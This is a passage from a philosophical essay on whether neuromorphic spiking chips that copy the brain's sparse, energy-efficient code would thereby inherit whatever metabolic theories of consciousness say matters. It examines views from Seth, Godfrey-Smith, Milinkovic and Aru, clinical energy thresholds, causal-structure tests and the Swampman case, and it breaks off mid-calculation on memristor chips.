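A spiking chip seems to fit only part of the mimicry pattern. The brain would be the model, sparse firing the observable trait, and the energy constraint the underlying feature. But there is no receiver whose reaction explains why the chip fires sparsely. Its engineers wanted to save power, and sparse firing can do that even if nobody looks at the spikes. Schwitzgebel and Pober give the example of someone who crosses a stream by following another person's path over the stones. If that person only wants to keep their feet dry, they are imitating rather than mimicking. A chip whose designers copied the brain to save power is also a case of imitation.

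A company could still use spikes for mimicry, for instance by making a chip's activity look like a brain recording to persuade customers that the chip was conscious. A system can also be a mimic in one respect and not another. Pan and colleagues' language model learned from human text, so by Schwitzgebel and Pober's account its sentences are largely mimicry, but its sparse spikes are not.

Pober and Schwitzgebel (2024) say in an earlier presentation that their arguments do not apply to AI that isn't built on mimicry. This removes one objection to treating a chip's sparse code as significant, but it gives no reason to do so. Engineers trying to save power would make the chip fire sparsely whether or not it had anything like a metabolism. Since sparse firing is about equally likely in both cases, it is almost no evidence of metabolism or of anything that depends on it.

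In trained networks, Wang's penalty produced sparse firing and Ali and colleagues' penalty produced prediction neurons, on processors with all the power they needed. These results count against the argument that a chip's sparse code is good evidence of an energy shortage because such a code could arise only in a system short of energy. Defenders of the inheritance claim could support that argument by replying that some traits appear only in systems that have the underlying feature. Schwitzgebel and Pober make this point about memory: the obvious way to behave reliably as if one has a long-term memory is to have one.

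The inheritance claim could still be true. Schwitzgebel and Pober treat a system's history as a guide to what we can reasonably infer about it, and leave open whether history makes a difference to consciousness. If a chip and a brain matched in everything that matters for consciousness, both would be conscious or neither would. Learning where a chip's code came from can remove a reason for thinking they match without showing that they differ.

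### Whether the brain's code is a leftover too

One objection is that the brain's code also comes from a past constraint. Natural selection acted on earlier generations, and a well-fed person inherits the result, much as a cactus in a greenhouse inherits its water-storing stem. If a chip's sparse code is only left over from a constraint that acted on something else, the same seems true of the brain's.

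The objection is right that age makes no difference. Chips even have something like an evolutionary history. Mead describes electronics as always moving towards less energy per computation, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, and designs that used too much power fell out of use. The main difference is that an animal that wastes energy may starve, while a chip that wastes energy just costs its owner more money.

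But the brain's code is also shaped during an animal's life. *Efficient Temporal Coding in the Early Visual System* points out that a code that is efficient for one set of inputs is inefficient for others, and that efficient codes can in principle develop through evolution or through learning within a lifetime. Learning may not respond to energy, though, because an animal might learn an efficient code only because it conveys more information. Underfed male mice are stronger evidence that the code responds to energy, because the precision of their visual neurons changed with their bodies' energy reserves.

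Most spiking chips have no equivalent of this. Their designers fixed the circuits, and training set the weights, before the chip began running. If the power supply falls too low, such a chip makes errors or stops, but it doesn't switch to a code that uses less energy. Engineers could change that. For example, Boahen outlines a device that collects its power from vibrations, and a device like it could be made to fire less when the vibrations weaken.

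Because of this objection, the chip's code therefore can't be dismissed merely because the constraint acted in the past. But a brain's coding still changes with its energy supply, while the chip's coding stays the same until the power fails.

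## What metabolic views of consciousness say matters

The way a brain encodes information can change with its energy supply, but whether this matters for consciousness depends on what metabolism contributes to consciousness. Functionalists can accept that no brain works without metabolism and still hold that metabolism only powers the process that matters for consciousness, as a wall socket powers a computer. A metabolic view therefore has to identify something else that metabolism contributes.

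| View | What consciousness depends on | Place of the brain's efficient code |
|---|---|---|
| Energy-shaped computation | Computation that energy limits helped to shape and that is inseparable from its material | One result of those limits, and part of what matters |
| Electrical rhythms | Large-scale rhythms that interact with spikes | Almost none |
| Entangled physiology | Mental functions that rely on the chemistry of cells | One part of a larger bundle |
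| Self-production | An organism's work to keep itself in existence | A means of staying alive |
| Brain energy | How much energy a brain uses, or how it organises that use | At most, a reason why experience takes little extra energy |

### Energy limits and the kind of computation

Milinkovic and Aru argue in *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness*, a talk about their 2025 paper, that brains perform a kind of computation that ordinary computers do not. This computation is hybrid, combining discrete events such as spikes with continuous quantities such as voltages and chemical concentrations. Its scales are also inseparable. A program can be moved from one laptop to another because it doesn't depend on the details of either laptop's transistors. But in a brain, Milinkovic says in Research in Estonia, "the algorithm is the substrate", so changing the physical process changes the computation.

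Milinkovic and Aru think energy limits led brains to reuse the same material at several scales, because keeping each scale separate would take too much energy. Energy also affects single cells. For example, some neurons use less energy per spike by adjusting their potassium channels instead of adding sodium channels.

Another of Milinkovic and Aru's examples is less convincing. Some neurons pool the spikes of many other neurons into a smoothly varying voltage instead of spiking themselves. They argue that this conveys more bits per second and saves energy. But by the 1998 estimate for the blowfly's retina, non-spiking neurons use about as much ATP per bit as spiking ones.

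Milinkovic and other colleagues have also measured how strongly large-scale brain activity depends on small-scale activity. The dependence was weaker in deep sleep and under the anaesthetics propofol and xenon than in wakefulness. It was also weaker in REM sleep, when people often have vivid dreams, so it doesn't simply track whether someone is having experiences. These studies measured brain activity, not energy use, so they can't show that energy limits caused the dependence.

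Seth describes a related argument about energy, based on Geoffrey Hinton's idea of "mortal computation". Ordinary software is immortal in that it can outlast any machine that runs it. This requires every machine to use energy to keep its 1s and 0s free of errors. Brains are very energy-efficient, so they probably don't do this, and their computations may be inseparable from the particular brain that performs them. This is a good reason to think that evolution did not make the brain's computations portable, but it doesn't rule out that another machine could perform them by using more energy.

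Seth thinks hardware can reduce what he calls substrate flexibility, the possibility of having the same mental states in some other material. He suggests that the more analogue or neuromorphic a chip is, the less flexibility its computations are likely to have. One of his examples is a set of chips that the researcher Adrian Thompson configured with an evolutionary algorithm, which kept the best-performing versions. Some of the circuits worked only because of where their components lay relative to the power supply, and others depended on the temperature of the room.

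SelfAwarePatterns' *Biological computation and the nature of software* (2025) makes the main objection to Milinkovic and Aru, which is that a digital machine can copy a continuous signal with an error much smaller than the signal's own noise. If a membrane potential fluctuates randomly by about 1 millivolt, storing it in steps of 0.1 millivolts adds an error of at most 0.05 millivolts. SelfAwarePatterns also points out that engineers separate software from hardware to make systems easier to understand and maintain. Evolution had no such need, so the lack of separate layers in brains may have nothing to do with consciousness.

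Milinkovic and Aru reply that digital systems only approximate continuous processes, whereas brains have them. Seth similarly argues that a simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet. A simulation is guaranteed to reproduce a thing only if that thing is itself a computation, and the two sides disagree about whether consciousness is one.

Efficient coding matters more on this view than on the other four, because energy limits help make the brain's computation what it is. But Milinkovic and Aru regard their conditions as necessary at best, not sufficient. An efficient code also need not depend much on its material, since the rule for the most efficient firing rate applies to chips as well as brains.

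### Electrical rhythms across the brain

Brains have slow electrical rhythms as well as spikes. Ions move back and forth across the membranes of many cells at once, usually without triggering a spike, and electrodes on the scalp can detect the result. In *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds* (2023), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith conjectures that felt experience depends on the combination of these large-scale rhythms and cell-to-cell signalling. He argues in *Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness* (2026) that a computer can take over the signalling fairly easily, but that a program that calculates a rhythm does not produce that rhythm in the machine.

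Much of the evidence comes from flies. Martyna Grabowska and colleagues showed flies two objects that flickered at different rates. Flies usually attend to the larger object, and brain rhythms of 20 to 30 cycles per second were in step with its flicker. The researchers then used light to activate a reward circuit in the flies, so that they associated the smaller object with reward. The flies became more likely to attend to the smaller object, and the rhythms fell into step with its flicker instead. In an earlier study, rhythms in the same range were much weaker when flies were in a sleep-like state.

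These experiments show that the rhythms accompany attention, not that they cause it. Godfrey-Smith acknowledges that changing the rhythms directly would be a better test. Researchers have done something like this by stimulating people's brains electrically through the scalp to make one slow rhythm more synchronised, and the people did better on memory tasks. This suggests rhythms affect what the brain can do, but it doesn't show that they change experience.

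Godfrey-Smith also compares the rhythms with experience, though he presents the comparison as speculative. At any moment, a person's experience includes sights, sounds, mood and bodily feelings, and a rhythm that spans the brain can likewise respond to many influences at once. The comparison is loose, because many things, including the weather, have an overall state that responds to several influences at once.

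Many neuroscientists regard the rhythms as a by-product. Neurons may oscillate simply because of how cells work, and oscillators tend to synchronise, as pendulum clocks do. The philosopher Ned Block also objects that electric lights expose people's brains to flicker all the time, which might disturb the rhythms but has no obvious effect on experience. Godfrey-Smith calls this a good question but does not answer it.

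Jellyfish-like animals have simple rhythms too, although they are probably not conscious. Godfrey-Smith expects consciousness to come in degrees, with no sharp line between conscious and non-conscious animals. His account requires sensing, acting and a point of view as well as a rhythm.

Metabolism matters in this view because the sodium–potassium pump maintains the ion differences that the rhythms need. But Godfrey-Smith allows that an artificial system with the right rhythms might not have to be alive. Efficient coding has almost no role in this view, since a brain could fire sparsely with or without the rhythms.

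### Mental functions that rely on cell chemistry

In a well-known argument for functionalism, a person's neurons are replaced one at a time with silicon devices that respond to every input exactly as the originals would, so the person's behaviour never changes. It seems odd to suppose that experience fades during the replacement, so silicon should be able to support experience.

The philosopher Rosa Cao argued in 2022 that mental functions depend on the chemistry of cells in too many ways for silicon replacements to work. As Seth explains, evolution builds on what is already there, so later functions rely on earlier details, even arbitrary ones. Nitric oxide, for example, carries signals by diffusing freely through cell membranes. A silicon replacement would have to detect it in too many places to be feasible.

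Spikes may also help to maintain the cell that produces them. Chintaluri and Vogels (2023) built a model in which some spikes protect a neuron from reactive oxygen species, molecules that damage proteins, lipids and DNA. The process begins in the mitochondria, which make ATP from a related molecule called ADP:

1. Mitochondria pass electrons from food along a chain of proteins to oxygen. This releases energy, which pumps protons across a membrane. The protons then flow back and drive the production of ATP.
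2. A quiet neuron uses little ATP, so ATP builds up and ADP becomes scarce.
3. With little ADP to convert, fewer protons flow back, and electrons back up along the chain.
4. Some electrons escape and react with oxygen too early, which produces reactive oxygen species.
5. If the neuron fires, sodium enters, and the sodium–potassium pump breaks down ATP to remove it. This produces ADP.
6. The mitochondria can then make ATP again, electrons move along the chain, and fewer escape.

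For Seth, this means that a neuron's spiking cannot be separated from its metabolism. The model shows how spikes could protect neurons, which is weaker evidence than an experiment showing that they do. A functionalist can also point out that other neurons respond to a spike the same way whatever caused it. A silicon device would not need protection, but it could track what the original neuron's ATP level would have been and fire at the same times.

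The model complicates the idea of an efficient code, because a spike that conveys nothing can still be useful by using up ATP. By the usual measure of bits per unit of energy, that spike is wasted. If Chintaluri and Vogels are right, the brain's pattern of firing is partly a code and partly cell maintenance, and firing too little can harm a neuron.

Godfrey-Smith, who credits Cao's influence, argues that no replacement would do exactly what a neuron does. One signal might arrive a millisecond late, and such differences would accumulate as more neurons were replaced. The person's behaviour would change slightly, so the thought experiment doesn't show that their experience would stay the same. Block objects that the thought experiment begs the question, because experience might change even if behaviour didn't.

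The philosopher David Chalmers answers the point about small differences by noting that neurons are noisy, so a replacement only has to stay within the range of responses the original might have given. Godfrey-Smith replies that neurons also change through their own activity, so small deviations build up. That seems right, but slightly different noise would also make a living brain drift from the course it would otherwise have taken. This drift would give the person a somewhat different future without ending their experiences.

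Cao's argument is therefore strongest as a warning about how hard it would be to copy a brain. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* points out that a simulated process can differ physically from metabolism and still perform a similar function. The physical difference alone does not show that consciousness needs biology.

### Organisms that keep themselves in existence

Unlike a stone, an organism must keep working to continue to exist. The philosopher Hans Jonas wrote that for an organism, "to be going is its very existence." Later writers developed this idea with the concept of autopoiesis, or self-production. A cell continually rebuilds its own parts and maintains the boundary around them, whereas a car factory produces cars and not itself.

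*From cacophony to hierarchy* names the philosopher Evan Thompson as a leading figure in a tradition that ties the mind to the body's interaction with its surroundings. In one version of this approach, things can go well or badly only for a system that maintains itself, so only such a system has a stake in what happens. The slogan "death grounds meaning", used by Bennett and colleagues in 2026, expresses this idea more starkly.

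Seth reaches a similar position by way of perception. He starts from the theory that the brain continually predicts its sensory signals and corrects its errors, and that experience is the brain's best guess about what caused those signals. The brain also predicts signals from inside the body, such as those from the heart, mainly to keep the body in a state in which it can survive. Seth suggests that emotions feel good or bad because they reflect how well this regulation is going. Regulation continues down to single cells, which have to keep rebuilding themselves, so there is no clear boundary between prediction and the processes that keep the body alive.

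Seth connects these levels with the free energy principle, a mathematical account of how living things maintain themselves. Free energy here measures how badly a system's predictions fit its signals. An animal that keeps it low tends to stay in the states it needs, such as a stable body temperature. Seth suggests that metabolism and perception minimise the same physical quantity, but he notes that researchers still dispute this and the principle's larger claims.

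Seth's view has a weaker and a stronger reading. On the weaker reading, only living things can have the organisation that consciousness needs, which might include electrical fields or very precise timing. On the stronger reading, which Seth favours, consciousness depends on the living material itself, much as digestion requires real food. Seth says his case may be "wrong altogether".

The biologist Nick Lane looks for the origin of feeling in single cells. Cells and mitochondria maintain a voltage of about 150 millivolts across a membrane only 5 nanometres thick, which produces an electric field of 30 million volts per metre. When a cell runs short of food or oxygen, the field changes, and so do the shapes of thousands of proteins. Lane sees these changes as the beginning of feeling. They show how a cell could register its own condition, but few people think that a thermostat, which also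 registers a condition, feels anything.

*From cacophony to hierarchy* presents the functionalist reply that self-maintenance may be a feature of human consciousness but not of consciousness in general. Brains evolved to keep bodies alive, so we should expect human feelings to concern the body. That doesn't imply that a system with nothing to keep alive would lack feelings.

The speed of fainting also favours this reply. A person whose brain loses its blood supply passes out within about ten seconds, long before the cells have missed much rebuilding. A loss of energy for signalling explains this more simply than a loss of self-production. Defenders of metabolic views could answer that metabolism is continuous and that rebuilding is only its slowest part, though this brings their view closer to one about energy supply.

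Bishop and Nasuto's *From Maps to Metabolism* gives a different argument for metabolism, claiming that computation depends on an observer. Suppose a circuit gives a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high. If high means 1, the circuit computes "and". If high means 0, the same circuit computes "or". A cell, by contrast, maintains its boundary however anyone describes it. Functionalists can reply that what matters is the circuit's pattern of causes and effects, which is the same under either label. Bishop and Nasuto answer that someone still has to decide which states and boundaries to count. But neuroscientists make the same kind of decision when they describe a brain, and this does not make the brain's workings depend on an observer.

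On this view, efficient coding is a side effect. Seth cites work by Sengupta and colleagues in which better predictions also saved energy, because a system that predicts well needs to make fewer changes that use a lot of energy. He also mentions Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit. By Sandberg's estimate, that minimum is a tiny fraction of the energy brains use, so it can have little influence on them. Seth's main concern is the regulation that keeps an organism alive, and an efficient code helps the organism meet the energy needs of that regulation.

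### How much energy a conscious brain uses

*Baseline brain energy supports the state of consciousness* (2009), by Robert Shulman and colleagues, proposes that being conscious at all requires high energy use across the brain. Particular experiences add little to this energy use. *How Energy Supports Our Brain to Yield Consciousness* puts the increase for a specific task at no more than 10%. Shulman and colleagues report that in rats, groups of neurons in a part of the cortex that processes touch fired 20 to 40 times per second when energy use was high and fewer than 10 times per second when it was low.

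Evidence from people comes mostly from patients with brain injuries. Patients in a vegetative state, also called unresponsive wakefulness, are awake at times but show no sign of awareness, while minimally conscious patients show some signs. *A Non-cognitive Behavioral Model for Interpreting Functional Neuroimaging Studies* describes a study of 41 such patients, in which brain glucose use averaged 42% of normal in the vegetative group and 55% in the minimally conscious group.

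In a follow-up study of 131 patients, *The Minimal Energetic Requirement of Sustained Awareness after Brain Injury*, Stender, Mortensen and colleagues (2016) report that patients recovered from unresponsiveness only above a sharply defined threshold, about 42% of normal glucose use in the cortex. According to Science-Based Medicine's *PET scans predict coma outcome*, glucose use accounted for current or imminent awareness in 94% of the patients, all but about eight, and predicted recovery in 88%. More recently, *Global glucose metabolism rate as diagnostic marker for disorder of consciousness* put the threshold at 41%.

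These results make a good case that a badly injured brain needs a minimum amount of energy for awareness, but the figures do not fit together perfectly. Vegetative patients in the first study averaged 42%, so perhaps half of them were above the second study's threshold. Some may have been about to recover, or the two studies may have measured glucose use differently.

It is also unclear whether the brain's total energy use matters or only the energy used in certain regions. In the study of 41 patients, the total distinguished the groups about as well as any region did. But *The Role of [18F]FDG PET Imaging for the Assessment of Vegetative State* describes another study in which patients with lower levels of consciousness used less glucose in the posterior cingulate cortex, an area towards the back of the brain. Their cerebellums used more glucose than those of healthy people.

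High energy use is clearly not enough for consciousness. *Consciousness as a Physical Process Caused by the Organization of Energy* (Pepperell, 2018) gives figures showing that total energy use tracks awareness poorly.

| State | Brain energy use compared with normal wakefulness |
|---|---|
| Non-REM sleep | about 85% |
| REM sleep | up to 100% |
| Minimal consciousness after injury | as low as 42% |

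The brain of a person in deep, dreamless sleep may use twice as much energy as that of a patient who is barely aware. Ketamine increases the brain's energy use but can still make people unresponsive. Shulman and colleagues accept that high energy use is not sufficient for consciousness, and mention locked-in syndrome as one example. This is a poor example, because locked-in patients are typically conscious but almost completely paralysed. They count as exceptions only because Shulman and colleagues define consciousness by behaviour.

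Low energy use might also be only a sign that neurons are damaged or silent. Suppose two brains had the same pattern of spikes, but in one the sodium and potassium flows overlapped as much as a squid's. By the two budgets for rodent cortex, that brain would use nearly 50% more signalling energy. It is hard to see why the extra energy use would make it more conscious. The clinical threshold is easier to understand as a minimum level of neural activity, measured indirectly through glucose use.

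Pepperell responds to the problem of totals by arguing that consciousness depends on how the brain organises its use of energy. His main evidence is a test in which researchers send a magnetic pulse into the brain, record the electrical response and measure how far a computer can compress the recording. A response that is widespread and hard to compress usually indicates consciousness. Pepperell points out that the electrodes detect voltages, a form of energy, and not information as such. But any physical measurement detects energy in some form, so the test fits equally well with the view that information processing is what matters.

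*A systems-level energetic framework for conscious processing* (Pollard-Wright, 2026) more cautiously proposes that the way the brain coordinates its energy supply across regions may limit how well those regions can work together, which conscious states seem to need. Pollard-Wright does not claim that energy produces consciousness, and acknowledges that there is no direct evidence for the proposed limit. A clear test of the proposal is whether measures of energy coordination predict how well brain regions work together more accurately than measures of neural activity alone.

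Efficient coding could explain why experience takes so little extra energy. Pepperell cites an estimate that consciously perceiving something raises energy use in primate brains by less than 6%. The researchers who made the estimate attribute the small increase to an efficient design in which neurons convey information by becoming less active as well as more active. Even if they are right, the estimate is not evidence that efficient coding makes perception conscious.

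### Would missing biology change what a system can do?

Defenders of metabolic views face a further choice, which Schwitzgebel's *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* describes for biological naturalism in general. They can say that computers lack the biology needed to do something important that conscious animals can do, such as behave as flexibly as a frog. Or they can say that a computer could match the frog in every obvious way and still not be conscious.

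Defenders who claim that computers can't match the frog need to name an ability that consciousness requires and show that computers can't realistically achieve it. Schwitzgebel thinks this will be difficult. The leading candidates include monitoring one's own mental states and combining large amounts of information, which computers seem able to do in principle.

If computers could match the frog's general abilities, defenders of metabolic views would have to explain why the frog has experiences and the computers have none. Consciousness would then make no difference to learning, planning or cooperation, which seems unlikely. Schwitzgebel adds that intelligent aliens have probably evolved with many different chemistries, and that it would be a strange coincidence if only those with chemistry like ours were conscious.

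The argument from aliens works well against the idea that consciousness needs carbon or particular proteins. It is weaker against metabolic views, because evolved aliens would presumably also have to take in energy and maintain themselves. Schwitzgebel could still ask why this feature matters more than other shared features.

Schwitzgebel places Godfrey-Smith among those who think missing biology would limit what a computer can do. Godfrey-Smith's more recent position is harder to classify. He suggests that nervous systems may make only a fine-grained difference to thinking but a large difference to feeling. He denies that two systems could differ in consciousness while doing exactly the same things, both internally and externally, so he can say that a computer without brain rhythms does something different internally. But if the computer could think and act almost as well without them, he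 would still have to explain why losing the rhythms would remove experience but little else.

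## Whether copying the code copies what metabolic views require

Metabolic views disagree about how much the brain's efficient code contributes to consciousness. A defender of the inheritance claim can still argue that a chip with the code has what matters:

1. Energy costs produced the brain's efficient code.
2. What matters about metabolism, as far as consciousness is concerned, is what it did to the brain's organisation.
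3. A spiking chip with an efficient code has that organisation.
4. So the chip has what matters about metabolism.

### Testing the premises

Premise 1 is probably partly true. Experiments on synaptic strength suggest that natural selection favoured efficient signalling, but cortical activity could also be sparse because sparseness helps memory or learning. The argument still works if the need to save energy was only one reason the code evolved. But if memory mattered more, a chip that fires sparsely is mostly using a solution to a memory problem, and its connection to metabolism is weaker.

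Premise 2 is more controversial. Milinkovic and Aru come closest to accepting it. In a passage quoted in Closer to Truth's *Malinkovic and Aru's Biological Computationalism*, they call metabolic constraints "constitutive forces, shaping how neural systems process, transmit, and integrate information". This phrase combines two ideas. Something that shaped a system can disappear afterwards, as a river can dry up after carving a valley, but something that constitutes the system has to remain. Premise 2 treats metabolism only as something that shaped the system. Milinkovic and Aru seem to think metabolism also constitutes it, since they add that a conscious system must "integrate energy, structure, and dynamics".

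*Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) objects that Milinkovic and Aru have not fully shown that these features are part of consciousness rather than part of how biology produces it. Energy costs may have shaped the brain in many ways that have nothing to do with experience. If so, premise 2 is false. Bishop and Nasuto would reject the premise for a different reason. In *From Maps to Metabolism*, they argue that consciousness needs physical processes grounded in metabolism, so copying their organisation is not enough. They do not rule out artificial consciousness.

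Premise 3 is the weakest, because sparse spiking is such a small part of the brain's organisation. If 3 neurons out of 100 are active at a time, there are 161,700 possible sets of active neurons. Sparseness doesn't determine which sets occur, what triggers them or what they cause. A random number generator could switch on 3 units out of 100. An energy-efficient code must also carry information, but its efficiency is how much information it carries for the energy it uses, regardless of what the receiver does with that information.

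The brain also has many features that a basic spiking unit lacks. According to Closer to Truth, dendrites transform their inputs before these reach the cell body, and the electric fields around neurons make neighbouring cells more or less likely to fire, even without a synapse. The gradual activity of an enzyme inside neurons can help determine when a whole network changes state. A leaky integrate-and-fire unit has only a running total and a threshold. A spiking chip does share the brain's signalling between cells, but Godfrey-Smith considers this the easiest part of brain activity to move to a computer.

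The argument therefore uses "organisation" in two senses. In premise 2 it means all the ways the need for energy shaped the brain, but in premise 3 it means only energy-efficient firing. No metabolic view would accept premise 2 if it used the narrower sense, and premise 3 would be false of existing chips if it used the broader one.

### Three causal structures

Even a chip with much more of the brain's organisation would be conscious only if that organisation produces experience. In a living brain, energy use, efficient codes and experience occur together, and at least three causal structures could explain this:

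- **Chain:** energy costs produce the code, and the code produces experience. Similarly, rain makes a road wet, and the wet road makes cars skid.
- **Common cause:** energy produces the code and experience separately. Similarly, low air pressure brings storms and also lowers the reading on a barometer.
- **Ingredient:** metabolism is part of what experience is, and the code merely accompanies it. Similarly, burning is part of what a fire is, and smoke accompanies it.

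Philosophers of science use screening off to distinguish a chain from a common cause. X screens off Y from Z if, once we know X, learning Y does not change the probability of Z. Suppose air pressure is low on 20% of days. Storms occur on 80% of low-pressure days and 10% of other days, and a barometer is right 90% of the time.

| What we know | Chance of a storm |
|---|---|
| The barometer reads low | 58% |
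| The barometer does not read low | 12% |
| The pressure is low, whatever the barometer reads | 80% |
| The pressure is not low, whatever the barometer reads | 10% |

The barometer helps us predict the storm only while we don't know the air pressure, because the pressure screens off the reading from the storm. Pushing the needle down by hand does not change the weather. In the rain example, the wet road screens off the rain from the skidding, so cars skid just as much if a burst pipe makes the road equally wet.

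If energy use shapes the neural code and the code produces experience, energy affects experience only through the code, so it would not matter how a chip got the code. If energy use causes the code and experience separately, copying the code onto a chip would not by itself produce experience, just as pushing down a barometer's needle does not bring a storm. If metabolism is an ingredient of experience, a chip with the code but no metabolism would lack experience.

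Copying the code is therefore enough only in a chain, and even then only if the code can produce experience without anything else in the brain. A pattern of spikes might, for example, produce experience only in the presence of certain chemicals or electrical rhythms.

### An experiment to distinguish them

To find out which structure is right, researchers would have to change the code and energy use independently. In an animal with light-sensitive channels in its neurons, they could make 100 neurons fire 4 times per second each, then make 8 of them fire 50 times per second while the rest stay silent. These are very different codes, but both contain 400 spikes per second, so they would use roughly the same energy. A more futuristic experiment would replace the ATP-powered pumps with an electrical device that moves the same ions.

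| Intervention | Chain | Common cause | Ingredient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the code but not energy use | Experience changes | Experience stays the same | Experience stays the same |
| Change energy use but not the code | Experience stays the same | Experience changes | Experience may change |
| Power the same ion movements without metabolism | Experience stays the same | Experience stays the same, if only the energy supply matters | Experience changes or disappears |

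Experience is difficult to measure. Klatzmann and Doerig (2026) point out in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* that all tests of consciousness ultimately depend on what people or animals do, including what people report. If every spike in the brain stays the same, so do the signals to the muscles, and a person will give the same report whether or not their experience has changed. The last two interventions would then have no visible result on any of the three structures.

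Klatzmann and Doerig argue that a biological view is untestable if it implies that biology matters without affecting how the brain processes information. They describe a blind patient who reported seeing simple shapes or flashes when researchers stimulated the visual part of the brain through implanted electrodes. On such a view, we could never rule out that the patient made the report without seeing anything. No experiment could therefore support the view, although this doesn't show that it is false.

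The effect of changing the code without changing energy use is easier to test. If people's reports changed, that would favour a chain over a common cause. Someone who thinks energy is a common cause could insist that only the reports had changed, not the experience, but they would need a reason to distrust reports here but not elsewhere.

Researchers could also keep one region's spikes the same while changing its energy use, and see whether this affects the rest of the brain through chemicals or electric fields. If reports changed, something besides that region's spikes must matter. The experiments on underfed mice can't settle the question, because the lack of food changed both energy use and the precision of the code.

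### Cases where energy and code come apart

If a person's brain cells suddenly had as much ATP as they could ever use, but every neuron kept firing exactly as before, energy would no longer be scarce. The neurons would still use the same amount, because the same spikes would let in the same amount of sodium. There is little reason to think this person's experience would fade. Well-fed mice are a mild real-life example. They see more precisely than underfed mice, and nothing suggests they are less conscious.

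So consciousness probably doesn't require energy to be scarce at the time. This helps the inheritance claim a little, because a chip with plenty of mains electricity isn't ruled out for that reason. But the imagined person still has a metabolism, so the case doesn't show that a chip can do without one. (In Chintaluri and Vogels's model, too much ATP harms quiet neurons, so in practice the code might not stay the same for long.)

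Suppose an ordinary processor reproduces every spike of a network running on a spiking chip, but also does the arithmetic for silent neurons. The processor does far more work to produce the same spikes. If the code is what matters, the simulation has it as much as the chip does, and the chip's energy saving is irrelevant.

Anyone who thinks the chip is more likely to be conscious must therefore point to its hardware. Seth thinks there may be no sharp line between simulating a process and implementing it, and that a machine comes closer to implementing it as it reproduces more of the physical detail. A digital spiking chip comes only slightly closer, because it sends a physical message for each spike but still calculates the leak as a number. Bishop and Nasuto argue in *From Maps to Metabolism* that building a computation into a physical mechanism does not by itself make the mechanism's states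 mean anything to the system.

Purkinje cells, which are neurons in the cerebellum, fire about 50 times per second. On a chip with 10-millisecond time steps, they would spike in about half of all steps. A chip that copied them accurately would not fire sparsely and might save no energy, though it would be as faithful to the brain as one that copied quiet cortical neurons.

The brain therefore has no single efficient code for a chip to inherit. A defender of the inheritance claim could choose the code of the cortex, because a few people are born without a cerebellum and are still conscious. But they would be choosing the cortex for its role in experience, not for how economically it fires.

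Neural codes can be sparser and more efficient under anaesthesia, which suggests that a sparse or efficient code is not enough for consciousness. In Boissonnet and colleagues' recordings from the mouse retina, the median baseline rate was 20 spikes per second in awake animals and 2 under anaesthesia. Each spike carried more information under anaesthesia, so by that measure the code was more efficient. Responses in the visual cortex of rats are also sparser under anaesthesia.

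The retina may be a poor guide to the parts of the brain that matter most for consciousness, and different anaesthetics have different effects. Even so, these results make it very unlikely that sparse firing is enough. A defender of the inheritance claim could reply, probably correctly, that anaesthesia disrupts the pattern of spikes across the brain, but then the pattern matters rather than its sparseness or efficiency.

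Anaesthesia can't show which causal structure is right, because it changes several things at once. Godfrey-Smith notes that brain rhythms also differ under anaesthesia. According to Seth, Lane has proposed that anaesthetics disrupt the mitochondrial processes that produce strong electric fields. A drug that changed those fields without changing how neurons fire would be a much better test of Lane's proposal.

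### A duplicate with no evolutionary history

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The lightning destroys him and, by chance, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks home and behaves just as Davidson would have. Davidson argued that Swampman would have no thoughts and would mean nothing by its words, because it had never had the contact with the world that gives words and thoughts their meaning.

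Swampman's neurons use an efficient code, but Swampman has no ancestors, so energy limits did not produce that code. Its cells still use glucose, pump out sodium and rebuild themselves, and it has the same brain rhythms, cell chemistry and energy use as Davidson had. On most metabolic views, Swampman therefore has what consciousness requires. The answer is less clear if consciousness depends on computation that energy limits shaped, although Swampman's brain performs the same computation as Davidson's did.

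This means defenders of metabolic views can't dismiss a chip just because natural selection never acted on it. They have to identify something the chip lacks now. Functionalists argue similarly that the origin of any trait doesn't affect what it currently does, so Swampman's heart pumps blood as well as Davidson's did.

In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), the philosopher Ruth Millikan argues that a trait's function depends on its history. The function is, roughly, whatever earlier versions of the trait did that explains why it was passed on. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but only pumping helped earlier animals survive, so only pumping is its function. The theory also explains how a heart can malfunction. A damaged heart still has the function of pumping blood even if it can't do so, which is hard to explain by looking only at what that heart does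 now.

On this theory, Swampman's heart has no function, and his sparse neural code isn't *for* saving energy. A chip, unlike Swampman, can have functions, because Millikan allows human-made objects to get them from their makers' purposes. If engineers chose sparse firing to save electricity, saving electricity is one of its functions. The chip's firing could therefore have much the same function as a brain's.

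But sharing that function does not make the chip conscious. Millikan held that a chance duplicate of a person would have no beliefs or hopes, yet allowed that its consciousness might be exactly like the original's. Fred Dretske went further in *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995) and accepted that such a duplicate, Swampman, would have no experience. But the function that matters in his theory is the senses' function of providing information about the world, not saving energy, so his theory doesn't support the inheritance claim either.

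The functionalists seem right that a trait's origin is irrelevant to what it does now. But that doesn't show that a chip's spikes do what a brain's do. In a neuron, a spike also activates the sodium–potassium pump, uses ATP and interacts with electrical rhythms. In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, Godfrey-Smith contrasts logical operations that have "no metabolic point" with the way even bacteria sense and respond to their surroundings to stay alive. A functionalist who counts a spike's metabolic and electrical effects as part of the brain's organisation could agree that origin is irrelevant and still deny that the chip has the right organisation.

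### Mortal computation and analogue chips

A digital spiking chip stores its weights as numbers, so another chip can hold an exact copy. No such copy is possible for a machine that performs what Hinton calls mortal computation. *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023) says that what such a machine has learned "dies" with the hardware.

Ororbia and Friston (2023), in *Mortal Computation*, give the example of a spiking neural network on a grid of memristors, electrical components whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through them. Each memristor's conductance, or how easily it carries current, acts as a weight. The current through each memristor equals the input voltage times its conductance, and the currents add up where the wires meet, so the circuit multiplies and adds without fetching weights from memory.

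Suppose a unit fires when its total current reaches 1.2 microamps. It receives inputs of 0.2 and 0.1 volts through memristors with conductances of 3 and 5 microsiemens:

0.2 × 3 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.1 microamps

The unit stays silent. On a second chip with the same settings, small manufacturing differences might make the conductances 3.6 and 5.5:

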